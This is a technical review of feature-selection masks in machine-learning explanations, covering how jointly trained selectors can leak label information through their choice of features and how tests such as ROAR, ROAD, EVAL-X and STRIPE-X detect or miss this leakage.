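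On 20,000 frames from a car-racing game, a standard autoencoder that received the full image had a mean squared error of 0.00165. With DDS, the error was 0.00134 when the mask kept 2% of the pixels and 0.00039 when it kept 4%. The error then rose slowly as the mask kept more pixels, reaching 0.00051 at 32%. A 32% mask can include every pixel in a 4% mask, so it can hold at least as much information. The increase must therefore come from training or from the later stage that compresses the masked frame into 32 numbers. This makes reconstruction error a poor guide to how much information a set of pixels contains, even when reconstruction is the only goal.

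Corcuera and colleagues also report that the gates rarely reach 1, which they say reduces explainability, and that forcing them to be hard made performance significantly worse in initial tests. Gates with values between 0 and 1 can also leak information about hidden pixels, because the selector receives the whole image and can change the pixel values it passes to the autoencoder. If a pixel has a value of 0.8, the selector can pass on 0.31 or 0.62 depending on what the hidden pixels contain.

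### Hybrid autoencoders for tabular data

In *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* (2025), Naor and Lindenbaum use reconstruction to prepare a model for a task with few labels. Their system, TANDEM, has two encoders, a neural network and a set of soft decision trees, each with its own gating networks. Both feed one decoder. Writing x̂ for a reconstruction and z for a compressed code, the loss is

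‖x − x̂ₙₙ‖² + ‖x − x̂ₜᵣₑₑ‖² + ‖x̂ₙₙ − x̂ₜᵣₑₑ‖² + 1 − cos(zₙₙ, zₜᵣₑₑ)

The first two terms penalize poor reconstruction from each encoder's output, and the last two penalize disagreement between the encoders. No term penalizes open gates, which corresponds to λ = 0 in the three-feature example.

Naor and Lindenbaum first trained this system on 2,000 unlabeled samples per class. They then discarded the trees, put a small classifier on top of the neural encoder and trained it on 50 to 1,000 labeled samples, with the gating network frozen. Across 19 classification datasets with 400 labels, TANDEM had a mean accuracy of 71.2%, the highest of the methods compared, and 69.7% without gates. It also had the lowest average error on 13 regression datasets. The gates' contribution there is unclear because the paper prints two tables for the comparison without gates, whose values differ by a factor of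 ten or more on some datasets.

These results support gating as a way to improve a model. Naor and Lindenbaum present the gates mainly as a learned way of varying the input, and they measured the masks much less than accuracy. On four datasets they report the average gate value, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.37 for the neural encoder and from 0.26 to 0.43 for the trees. The correlation between the two sets of gates was 0.88 on road-safety data but only 0.34 on eye-movement data, although both sets were learned from the same samples with the same reconstruction target. If these masks were offered as explanations, the features listed for an eye-movement sample would depend a good deal on which encoder selected them.

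### Matching the activity of a fixed model

For a post-hoc mask, the designer can instead run a trained classifier on the full image, record the activity of one or more internal layers, and look for a small part of the image that produces nearly the same activity. Unlike rebuilding the input, this ties the mask to one particular model.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, used one layer. They filled the hidden pixels with grey, random noise or a blurred copy of the image, and minimised

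‖f_ℓ(filled image) − f_ℓ(x)‖² + α × average gate value

where f_ℓ(x) is the activity of layer ℓ. They chose the last layer that still records where things are in the image. The first term is zero if every gate is open, so only the second pushes the mask to shrink.

On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, this loss highlighted both animals, whichever class the user had asked about. The layer represents everything in the foreground, so the mask has to keep all of it to match the layer. This is the same problem as with x₃, but inside the network, because activity that has no bearing on "zebra" still counts toward the match. Du and colleagues therefore added a second stage of training that ties the mask to the output for the chosen class.

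Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, combined both aims in one loss and matched activations at five layers of a frozen image classifier, ResNet-18. For each layer, the loss penalises the distance between the activations on the full image and on the masked one. Two terms apply to the output, one penalising changes in the class probabilities and the other a low probability for the original class. Three more penalise masks that are large, fragmented, or have values far from both 0 and 1. The last term replaces the hidden pixels with random noise and penalises a change of class, which is a form of the probabilistic sufficiency described earlier.

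In *EXP-CAM* (2025), a longer paper on the method, Suhail, Anand and Sethi train the network that outputs the mask from scratch on each image, which takes seconds. With the matching terms alone, the mask kept nearly the whole image. With the full loss, it kept about 5% of a photograph of a dog and 1% to 2% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, or 8 to 16 pixels.

Some examples give a developer a specific guess to check. When ResNet-18 labeled a wooden toilet seat a paint brush, the mask fell almost entirely on the seat's decorative print. But the weights in the loss differed from image to image. The penalty weight on mask area was 5.3 for a jackfruit and 80 for a window shade, so a larger mask doesn't mean that the classifier used more of the picture.

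A more serious problem is that masking can raise the classifier's confidence. On the photograph of the dog, confidence was 0.26 for the full image and 0.53 for the masked one. Suhail and colleagues attribute the increase to the removal of irrelevant background pixels, but removing pixels that were irrelevant to the classifier would have left its confidence at 0.26. Either the background had been lowering the score or the black fill raised it, and in the first case the mask hid something that affected the original output. The loss encourages such increases because its term for the original class is lowest when the masked image gets a probability of 1. In the *EXP-CAM* examples, that term has 3 to 16 times the weight of the term for keeping the probabilities the same.

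Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026), in *Med-CAM*, applied the method to four kinds of medical image and found the same pattern. Average confidence rose from 85% to 96% on slides of breast tissue and from 75% to 93% on photographs of skin lesions. If a classifier gives a diagnosis of melanoma only 75% confidence, the doctor would like to know what evidence counts against the diagnosis, and a mask trained this way tends to remove that evidence. *Med-CAM* compares its masks with those of an older method by showing examples side by side. It doesn't score its own masks against lesions outlined by doctors, so the claim that they mark the diagnostic tissue is based on how they look.

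### The case for the term

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to include a reconstruction term, and the three-feature example shows one. A mask trained only to predict the label becomes empty once λ exceeds 1, while one trained to rebuild the input doesn't until λ exceeds 2, because opening one gate recovers both copies of the signal.

Many designers would use both objectives, with a weight ρ on the reconstruction error. In the example, the combined loss drops the noise feature if λ is above ρ and keeps the signal if λ is below 1 + 2ρ. With ρ = 0.1, any λ between 0.1 and 1.2 gives a mask that keeps the signal and drops the noise, compared with a range of 0 to 1 for label prediction alone. A small reconstruction term therefore gives some protection against empty masks and raises the minimum λ only slightly, while a large one brings the noise back. On real data the designer doesn't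 know which features are noise and can't calculate the range in advance.

The reconstruction term gives only limited protection against empty masks, since IDC still produces them at λ = 100. The order of training may matter as much as the term. IDC's autoencoder learns to use every feature before the selector is added, so closing a useful gate immediately raises the loss. This makes early collapse, a risk in joint training, less likely.

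The term also needs no labels, so masks can be used for clustering, and TANDEM can learn from thousands of unlabeled samples before it trains on a few hundred labeled ones. It can keep structure that a label loss would discard. For the chest-pain patient, the best mask for prediction dropped the X-ray. The X-ray's contents can't be inferred from age or the heart scan, so a mask trained for reconstruction would tend to keep it. A doctor who wants a short description of the patient may prefer that mask, though it is a worse explanation of why the model predicted death.

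### Why a good reconstruction doesn't prove a mask faithful

If a decoder can rebuild every feature from a masked input, it is tempting to conclude that the mask kept all the information and that the hidden features were redundant. Oosterhuis and colleagues give a small example where this is false. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. The selector uses these masks, with ∅ for a closed gate:

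| Features | Mask | What the decoder receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, ∅ | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | ∅, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ∅, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ∅, ∅ | 0 |

The four rows contain eight feature values, and the masks show three of them, so they hide 62.5%. Yet each row produces a different masked input, so the decoder can learn to recover both features and the label without error. Because the features are independent, a visible value gives no information about a hidden one, so the missing information must come from the choice of mask.

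In the third row, the decoder receives a 0 for the second feature and nothing for the first. If the first feature had also been 0, the selector would have closed both gates. So the first feature must be 1, and so must the label. A person reading the mask would attribute the prediction to the second feature, which added nothing to the sum, and would not see the first feature, which produced the label.

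A reconstruction loss rewards this kind of code. Each feature has a variance of 0.25, so with λ = 0.1 the average loss is 0.5 for showing neither feature, 0.35 for always showing one and 0.2 for always showing both. The masks in the table have an average loss of 0.075, because they show 0.75 features on average and the reconstruction error is zero. Gradient descent may not find such a code, but if it does, the loss won't push it toward a different one.

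Redundant features make such codes easier to build. In the three-feature example, the selector can keep x₁ when the noise, x₃, is positive and x₂ when it is negative. The decoder then gets both the signal and the sign of x₃ from one open gate. If the noise is normally distributed, this reduces the error on x₃ from 1 to about 0.36, so for any λ above 0.36 the code has a lower loss than opening a second gate for x₃. The choice between two identical features, which looked arbitrary but harmless, can therefore carry information about a third, hidden feature when it varies from sample to sample.

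Activation matching is less exposed to this problem because its classifier is frozen and can't learn a private code with the selector. The classifier can still react to the outline of the mask against a black fill. IDC is more exposed because its encoder and decoder train together with its selector, and its diversity term rewards masks that differ between samples. With four open gates, IDC still sorted 78% of the digits correctly. Four pixel values provide little information for telling ten digits apart, so the positions of the open gates probably carried some of the information.

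## How a switched-off feature can still affect the prediction

The positions of the open gates can carry information because the selector uses every feature to choose which ones to keep. Each feature therefore has two routes to the output. Its value can pass through its own gate to the predictor, or it can change which gates the selector opens. Closing the feature's gate blocks only the first route.

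### Both routes in one derivative

The derivative of a model's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Take a very simple predictor, which multiplies each gated feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ gᵢ(x)

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i and gᵢ(x) is its gate, which depends on the whole input. If the gates were constants, the derivative with respect to feature j would be wⱼgⱼ, and closing gate j would bring it to zero. But the gates also change with xⱼ, so the product rule adds a second part:

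∂f/∂xⱼ = wⱼ gⱼ(x) + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ

The first term is the effect of the feature's value, and the sum is the feature's effect through the selection. When gⱼ = 0, the first term is zero, but the sum usually isn't.

Suppose a model of this kind assesses the chest-pain patient, with a weight of 0.1 on both the heart scan and the X-ray. Troponin's own gate is always 0. As troponin rises from 30 to 50, the scan's gate rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the X-ray's gate falls from 1 to 0. If the patient has a scan score of 8, an X-ray score of 2 and a troponin of 40, both gates are at 0.5 and the output is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. One more unit of troponin raises the scan's gate by 0.05 and lowers the X-ray's by the same amount, so the output's derivative with respect to troponin is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03. At a troponin of 45 the output is 0.65, although the predictor never receives the troponin value.

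A derivative can also miss this effect. At a troponin of 80, the gates are at 1 and 0 and a small change doesn't move them, so the derivative is zero. But lowering troponin to 10 swaps the gates and changes the output from 0.8 to 0.2. Hard gates have a zero derivative almost everywhere, so a zero gradient at the patient's own values is weak evidence that a hidden feature had no influence.

Puli and colleagues describe the same split in terms of information. A masked input gives the predictor the values of the selected features, and it also reveals which features the selector chose for that sample. In their example, a selector keeps a patient's height when the full record points to pneumonia, and hair colour when it points to a cold. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but a predictor can diagnose the patient as accurately from the masked record as from the full one, because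 all of the useful information comes from the choice of feature.

### One pixel per digit

Jethani and colleagues showed that trained models do this in practice. They got their one-pixel result for L2X on handwritten digits by searching for the sparsest masks that kept a method's accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% reached by a model that saw every pixel. They then gave the same masked images to a separate model that had trained on random masks, so it could not have learned what L2X's choices meant. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

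They repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and the masks kept or removed blocks of pixels:

| Images | Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| Digits | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Chest X-rays | L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-rays | INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% |

About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so guessing would give roughly 50%. With only 300 test images, neither 54.0% nor 52.3% is clearly better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the masks from four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. INVASE had an average rank of 2.85 and L2X had 3.57, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

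INVASE's result on the digits is harder to interpret. Its accuracy of 50.3% is far above guessing, yet Jethani and colleagues report that INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, so its masks could encode little about which digit was shown. Part of the gap may come from the separate model, which was trained on images with about half their pixels visible and so had little training on sparse masks. That can't explain L2X's 96.0%, because the brightness of one pixel isn't enough to identify digits that accurately.

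A third jointly trained model, BASE-X, is further evidence that the problem is not specific to L2X or INVASE. Jethani and colleagues built it as a control, with the same penalty and gradient method as their remedy for leakage. Its accuracy on the digits fell from 92.8% to 56.9% under the separate model. For some 1s and 7s, it selected only a few pixels or none. Even an empty mask can identify a digit if the selector reserves it for that digit.

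### Why joint training rewards a code

Jethani and colleagues prove that minimizing the usual loss leads to this. They show in their first lemma that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector and predictor with the lowest possible loss keep at most one feature per sample.

The proof constructs a code that reserves ten pixels, one for each digit. Given an image of a 3, the selector classifies it from the whole image and opens only the pixel reserved for 3. The predictor checks which pixel is open and outputs "3". The prediction error is zero, and the sparsity penalty is λ. A mask that keeps 15 pixels along the outline of the digit has a penalty of 15λ and can't have a lower error. The code therefore has the lower loss for any λ above zero, and raising λ to get a shorter explanation increases its advantage.

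In this arrangement the selector does all the classifying, and the mask doesn't show how. The usual measures don't reveal the problem either, because the system is accurate and very sparse.

The code needs few open gates because even a sparse mask has many possible patterns. Opening one pixel among 784 gives 784 patterns, and the code needs only ten. The code also works when labels are uncertain, a case Jethani and colleagues cover in another lemma. The selector then needs one pattern for each level of risk it has to convey. The chest-pain table has four columns, so opening at most one gate gives five patterns, which could stand for risks of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Patients at 70% might all get the mask that keeps only the X-ray, whatever the X-ray shows. With eleven features and at most two open gates, there are 67 patterns.

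Replacing zeros with another fixed value doesn't prevent this. If each closed column contains its average, the predictor can still detect which columns are closed, because a real measurement almost never equals the average exactly.

The lemma describes the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. But a code could plausibly develop in small steps. Early in training, the selector might by chance open one pixel slightly more often for 1s than for other digits. The predictor learns this correlation because it improves the predictions. Opening that pixel for a 1 now lowers the loss, so the next updates make the selector do it more consistently. If the predictor were fixed and had never learned the correlation, opening the pixel more often for 1s would not lower the loss.

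Some codes would look sensible to a reader. Puli and colleagues imagine film reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." Across all the reviews, "terrible" is a stronger sign of a bad rating than "not great". A selector can use "not great" to predict a bad rating, then keep only "terrible", which describes the reviewer's day. The reader sees a negative word next to a negative prediction and has no reason to object.

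### Why switch features go missing

The digit code makes the visible values irrelevant. A subtler kind of leakage involves a switch feature, such as troponin, that determines which other features matter. In this case, the predictor does use the values it receives, and the mask omits only the switch.

The second lemma from Jethani and colleagues explains why. Suppose the label follows a decision tree, and each branch ends in a different set of features. One selector keeps age, troponin and the relevant image. Another leaves troponin out, as in the chest-pain example, and the predictor infers the right rule from which image is open. Both systems predict equally well, but the second has one fewer open gate, so its loss is lower by λ for every patient. Leaving troponin out therefore gives a lower loss however small λ is.

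Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets with eleven features, where the sign of feature 11 determines which of the others affect the label. Feature 11 matters for every sample, so a faithful mask would always keep it. These are the shares of samples in which it was kept:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% |

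INVASE's masks were otherwise good, since at most 3.1% of the features it kept were irrelevant. Its AUROC on the first dataset fell from 0.803 with its own predictor to 0.740 with the separate model. This drop was much smaller than on the digits, presumably because the visible values contained most of the information.

The lemma implies that the best jointly trained system would never keep the switch, yet INVASE and L2X both kept it fairly often. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training in INVASE. L2X, they say, must select a fixed number of features, which can leave a spare place that the switch can fill without harming the prediction.

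This kind of leakage can occur without a sparsity penalty. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model that predicts as well as possible. Its highest attention weight always falls on feature 1 or feature 2, depending on the sign of feature 3. Someone who kept only the highest-weighted feature would never see feature 3, even though it determines which of the other two matters.

### How often a switch can go unreported

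The second lemma doesn't apply if both branches use the same features in different ways. Suppose the heart scan matters at every troponin level, but the predictor should read it differently above and below 40. The scan's gate is then open in both cases, so it doesn't show which side of 40 the troponin is on. In an appendix to *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson and colleagues prove that the mask can still leave out the switch, because the switch's own gate can encode which branch applies.

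Suppose 70 in 100 patients have a troponin of 40 or below. The selector closes the troponin gate for those patients and opens it for the other 30. The predictor learns that a closed gate means 40 or below. Troponin affects the label only by being above 40 or not, so every prediction stays the same, while the average penalty falls by 0.7λ. Closing the gate for the smaller group instead would reduce the penalty by only 0.3λ.

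The general result is a lower bound on how often a switch can go unreported. If a switch affects the label only through the range, or cell, that its value falls in, some selector and predictor leave it unreported as often as its most likely cell occurs. This pair has a lower loss than the pair that always reports the switch. The result also covers numerical outcomes and switches that affect the label directly. One example from Ellinson and colleagues is a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. They add that the result shows only that such a pair exists, so a particular training run may miss the code or find one that hides the switch more often.

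They then reran the synthetic tests, training each method 20 times on each of the three datasets. Feature 11 is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the bound is 50%. INVASE selected the switch in about 51% of samples and L2X in about 58%. These rates appear to agree closely with the theory.

The switch, feature 11, was almost the only relevant feature that INVASE left out. Its masks contained 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features on the three datasets. When Ellinson and colleagues added feature 11 to every mask that lacked it, these figures all rose to at least 99.8%.

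For L2X, the agreement could easily be a coincidence. It had to keep five of the eleven features, and five picked at random would include the switch 45% of the time. Roughly half or more of the features it kept were irrelevant, so poor selection in general could explain much of its result. A missing switch also doesn't prove leakage. LIME, which explains an already trained model by fitting a simple linear model around each sample, reported the switch only 18% of the time, even though it has no jointly trained predictor that could learn a code.

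A selector that never reports the switch would have a lower loss than one that reports it in 50% of samples. Because the branches in these datasets use different features, its predictions would be equally good and its penalty smaller. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the tests with features that were correlated to varying degrees, training once per dataset at each level. At a correlation of 0.1, INVASE came close to never reporting the switch, including it in an average of 5.9% of samples. At the other levels, the average was between 55% and 84%. Users therefore can't correct for leakage by assuming that a switch goes unreported about half the time.

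### An example with three bits

Puli and colleagues use a small example to separate what a value shows from what the choice of feature shows. Three bits, a, b and c, are independent coin flips. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector reads all three bits and keeps only the one that the label follows, so it never keeps c. Here are the four equally likely cases in which a = 1:

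| a | b | c | Mask keeps | Chance that the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | a | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | b | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | b | 0.1 |

Knowing only that a = 1 leaves all four rows possible. Guessing that the label is 1 would then be right 70% of the time, the average across the rows. A predictor that has learned how the selector opens gates can do better. If it receives a = 1 through an open gate, the input must be in one of the first two rows, where the same guess is right 90% of the time. The extra 20 percentage points come from c, which the mask hides.

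When a and b differ, flipping c changes which value the predictor receives and reverses its prediction. An analyst who checked the hidden features one at a time would miss this and conclude that the mask had correctly left c out, because c alone does not help predict the label, which is 1 half the time whatever c is.

### Two definitions of leakage

Puli and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. Suppose a mask keeps the set of features v, and their values are a. The mask is "encoding" if

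P(label | values a, selector chose v) ≠ P(label | values a)

for some group of masked inputs that occurs with a probability above zero. In the example, with a = 1, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.7. The definition is equivalent to two conditions that must hold together. The visible values must leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose this set, and learning that it did must change the probability of the label. Here, a = 1 leaves the choice open, because c could be 0 or 1. The chance that the label is 1 is 0.9 if the selector chose a and only 0.5 if it didn't.

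Oosterhuis and colleagues define two kinds of leakage. Label leakage uses essentially the same comparison as encoding. Feature leakage applies it to the hidden features instead:

P(hidden features | visible values, mask) ≠ P(hidden features | visible values)

The three-bit example has both kinds of leakage. If we know only that a = 1, the chance that c = 1 is one half, but if we also know that the mask kept a, c = 1 is certain. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds exactly when the probability of each mask depends only on the values that mask keeps.

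Label leakage always involves feature leakage, because a selector that reads only the features can reveal the label only by revealing something about the features it hides. But feature leakage can occur without label leakage. The earlier selector, which keeps one of two identical copies of a signal when the noise is positive and the other when it is negative, is an example. Its mask reveals the sign of the noise but nothing new about the label, because either copy already determines the label exactly. Puli and colleagues count a similar case, where noise decides which feature to keep, as not encoding.

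Oosterhuis and colleagues give two reasons for also ruling out feature leakage. First, a mask that reveals hidden values hasn't really excluded them. Second, they argue that if features correlate with labels, leaking one means leaking the other. The noise feature is an exception to the second reason.

The stricter definition is also closer to what most readers want from a mask. Suppose the two copies are slightly different readings of the same signal, such as two blood pressure measurements. The hidden noise feature still determines which one the predictor receives, so changing it can change the prediction. The mask isn't encoding, but the claim that only the selected features influence the prediction is false. Under the condition from Oosterhuis and colleagues, changing a hidden feature can't change the mask, so with hard gates and no randomness, the predictor receives the same input and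 gives the same output. Such a mask is faithful in the sense used here, while one that only avoids encoding may not be.

This strict condition can prevent the selector from adapting to the patient. Suppose it must keep exactly one of the heart scan and the X-ray, and every combination of scores can occur. The chance of keeping each one may depend only on its own score, and the two chances must add up to 1. If a higher scan score raised the chance of keeping the scan, the chance of keeping the X-ray would have to fall even though the X-ray hadn't changed, which would violate the condition. Both chances must therefore be constant, so the selector has to choose without using the patient's scores. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this blind selection and accept it as unavoidable. A selector that keeps more features can still adapt, as long as the features that guide its choice are among those it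 keeps. For example, it may always keep troponin, and add the scan when troponin is above 40 and the X-ray otherwise.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods for leakage on a small problem, where their condition can be checked exactly. The problem has ten binary features in five pairs. The label is calculated by multiplying the two features in each pair, adding the five products and squaring the total. They approximated the lowest error that any selector without leakage could reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE and TabNet all had errors below that limit, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted the label perfectly with two features, although a person using only the feature values would need at least one from each of the five pairs.

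Every method trained on all 1,024 possible inputs, so the test shows that these methods learn codes but not how well the codes work on new data. The test also shows that a method that keeps the switch may still use such codes. On two of the synthetic datasets with a switch, Oosterhuis and colleagues found that TabNet kept feature 11, the switch, in about 99% of samples.

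## How to test whether a mask shows the features the model uses

A mask can look sensible and still leak, so it needs testing. Most tests remove some features and measure how well a model predicts from the rest. The tests differ in which features they remove and which model makes the prediction, and a leaking mask can pass or fail depending on those choices.

### Deleting features from a fixed model

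The test that takes the least compute changes only the input to a trained model. Removing the features in the mask should damage the prediction, and removing all the others should not. NLP researchers call the damage "comprehensiveness" in the first case and "sufficiency" in the second. The L2X test on film reviews, in which ten words usually gave the same class as the whole review, was a sufficiency test.

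The tester has to fill in the features that a mask hides, and the values chosen can change the result. Suppose a fixed model receives all four of the chest-pain patient's measurements and applies the earlier rule, which uses the heart scan if troponin is above 40 and the X-ray otherwise. The mask keeps age and heart scan. If the tester sets troponin and the X-ray to 0, the model uses the X-ray and outputs "low risk", so the mask fails. If the tester sets them to their averages, say 50 for troponin and 4 for the X-ray, the model uses the scan and outputs "high risk", so the mask passes. It passes even though it leaves out troponin, which the model uses to choose between the scan and the X-ray.

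Any filling also produces inputs unlike the training data, and models react to these differently. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compares a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As random patches were removed, ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions, while the transformer kept its predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. Since the patches were random for both networks, a deletion score partly measures how a network reacts to missing patches.

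A developer can inflate a model's deletion scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. This is possible because the scores depend on the model's output on fragments, either a few selected words from a review or the review with those words cut out. These fragments rarely resemble each other or the whole review, so a model can behave differently on them than it does on whole reviews.

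The obvious way to test a built-in mask is to run the system's own predictor on the masked input. The predictor can handle missing features because it trained on masked inputs, but it also learned any code that the selector uses to signal the answer through its choice of features. L2X's one-pixel masks pass this test with 96% accuracy.

### Retraining on masked inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019, which deals with the unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on them. The tester scores the features of every training and test image, blanks out the highest-scoring share, trains a new network of the same design on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall in accuracy is a good result because it suggests that the removed features carried the information. The tester can also train on only the selected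 features, in which case high accuracy is the good result.

Jethani and colleagues object that the new network can learn a code as easily as the old one did. If it trains on digit images masked down to one pixel, it will learn which pixel stands for which digit, and the mask will get a nearly perfect score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separated the two sources of information in a ROAR score. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. I(A; B) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Then

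I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third can cancel the second, but only if the mask is hard to make out in the altered image. When every removed pixel has the same colour, a network can recover the mask almost perfectly, so the third term is close to zero and cancels almost none of the second.

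Rong and colleagues measured how much a mask's shape contributes by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It classified CIFAR-10 images with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. The masks came from standard scoring methods applied to a trained classifier, so class information can get into a mask even when no selector is trained jointly with a predictor.

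The shape of the removed region can also make a good mask look bad. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right, and the mask correctly marks the object. After the tester removes those pixels, the position of the hole still gives the answer, so accuracy doesn't fall and the mask gets a poor score.

ROAD makes removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. A scoring method should rank about equally well whether the tester removes the most important pixels first or the least important. ROAD made these rankings much more consistent, raising the correlation between them from −0.01 with a fixed fill to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, so ROAD skips the retraining and takes 33 seconds per method, while ROAR takes over an hour. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*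 (2024) points out that ROAD works only for images. In a table of medical records, for example, averaging the columns on either side of a patient's troponin level wouldn't give a reasonable estimate of it.

Neither test reveals much about a particular model, because both depend on the true labels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an example with two random bits, where the label equals the first bit. An explanation that always points to the first bit gets the best possible ROAR score, whichever bit the model uses. Puli and colleagues note that the literature often blurs the difference between explaining data and explaining a model. They recommend scoring the mask against labels drawn from the model's predictions when the goal is to explain the model. The same change would improve most of the tests below.

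### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for a test. A test detects leakage weakly if only masks without leakage can get the highest possible score, and strongly if every mask without leakage scores higher than every mask with it. Weak detection is enough for someone who can search all masks for the best one, but comparing two given masks requires strong detection.

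Puli and colleagues apply these standards to ROAR and FRESH. The name FRESH comes from a training method in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, but they use it for a test. Both tests measure how well the label can be predicted from the features that the mask leaves out. ROAR blanks the selected features, and FRESH removes them without leaving gaps. A mask gets the highest score if the remaining features predict the label no better than guessing.

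Both fail even the weak standard, as the three-bit example shows, where the switch c determines whether the label follows a or b. When c = 1, the label follows a. The leaking mask keeps a and leaves b and c for the test, but neither helps predict the label, so the test can only guess. The same happens when c = 0, with b in place of a. The mask therefore gets a perfect score although it never shows the switch. Cutting out the gaps, as FRESH does, makes no difference, because a switch is useless for prediction once the feature it points to has been removed.

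### Scoring with an evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X, the test that exposed L2X's one-pixel masks. It trains a separate evaluator model on inputs in which each feature is shown or hidden at random with equal probability, so the masks carry no code for the label that the evaluator could learn. With enough training, the evaluator learns the probability of the label given any set of visible values. The tester then gives it the selector's masked inputs and records the log probability it assigns to the correct label. A high score means that the visible values themselves predict the label.

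In the three-bit example, a predictor that uses the code gives the correct label an average log-probability of −0.33. EVAL-X gives the matching label a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, so its average is −0.44. The gap comes from leakage. The best possible mask, which keeps c together with the bit it points to, scores −0.33 under EVAL-X.

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X detects leakage in the weak sense that no leaking mask gets the highest score. To get that score, a mask's visible values must predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of mask can't leak any further information about the label.

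This guarantee no longer holds if the designer limits the number of features. With a limit of one, the three-bit selector can't keep both the switch and the relevant bit. A mask that always keeps *a* doesn't leak but scores only −0.61, and one that always keeps *c* scores −0.69. The leaking mask scores −0.44, the best that any one-feature mask can get. EVAL-X is therefore not a strong detector, and someone who uses it to choose among short explanations may choose one that leaks. This is a serious weakness because most people want short explanations.

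Accuracy is worse than log-probability for detecting leakage. With the leaking mask, the evaluator always predicts the visible bit and is right 90% of the time, the same as with the best mask. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several leaking masks matched the best mask on both accuracy and AUROC. A large fall in EVAL-X accuracy, like the one on L2X's digits, is still good evidence of leakage, but a mask can leak without causing one.

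The guarantee also assumes a perfect evaluator. In another example from Puli and colleagues, the label depends on two bits, and two other features are noise. A badly trained evaluator predicts 1 whenever only the first noise feature is visible and 0 whenever only the second is. A selector can work out the label and show the matching noise feature, so the mask gets a perfect score even though it shows only noise. Puli and colleagues mention an experiment on photographs of retinas in which small selections scored higher than the whole image, which could not happen with a perfect evaluator. Hsia and colleagues report that a simple method that encodes the label can inflate EVAL-X scores arbitrarily.

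### STRIPE-X: a penalty for leakage

STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues built to meet the strong standard, subtracts an estimate of leakage from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × leakage

Leakage here is the mutual information between the label and the fact that the selector chose this set of features, given the values in the set. It is zero exactly when the mask doesn't leak information about the label. The tester chooses the weight α, and Puli and colleagues used 20. For the three-bit example, the exact scores are:

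| Mask | EVAL-X | Leakage | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the bit that c points to | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

A mask without leakage cannot score below −0.69 here, because that is the score for guessing a label that equals 1 in half of the cases. Any lower score therefore indicates leakage, and the tester doesn't need a second mask for comparison.

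The proof of strong detection shows that, for a given pair of masks, one with leakage and one without, a large enough α ranks them correctly. The α required depends on how much the first mask leaks, and because leakage can be arbitrarily small, no single α works for every mask. For example, with α = 20, a mask with an EVAL-X score of −0.33 and leakage of 0.01 would score −0.53 and pass.

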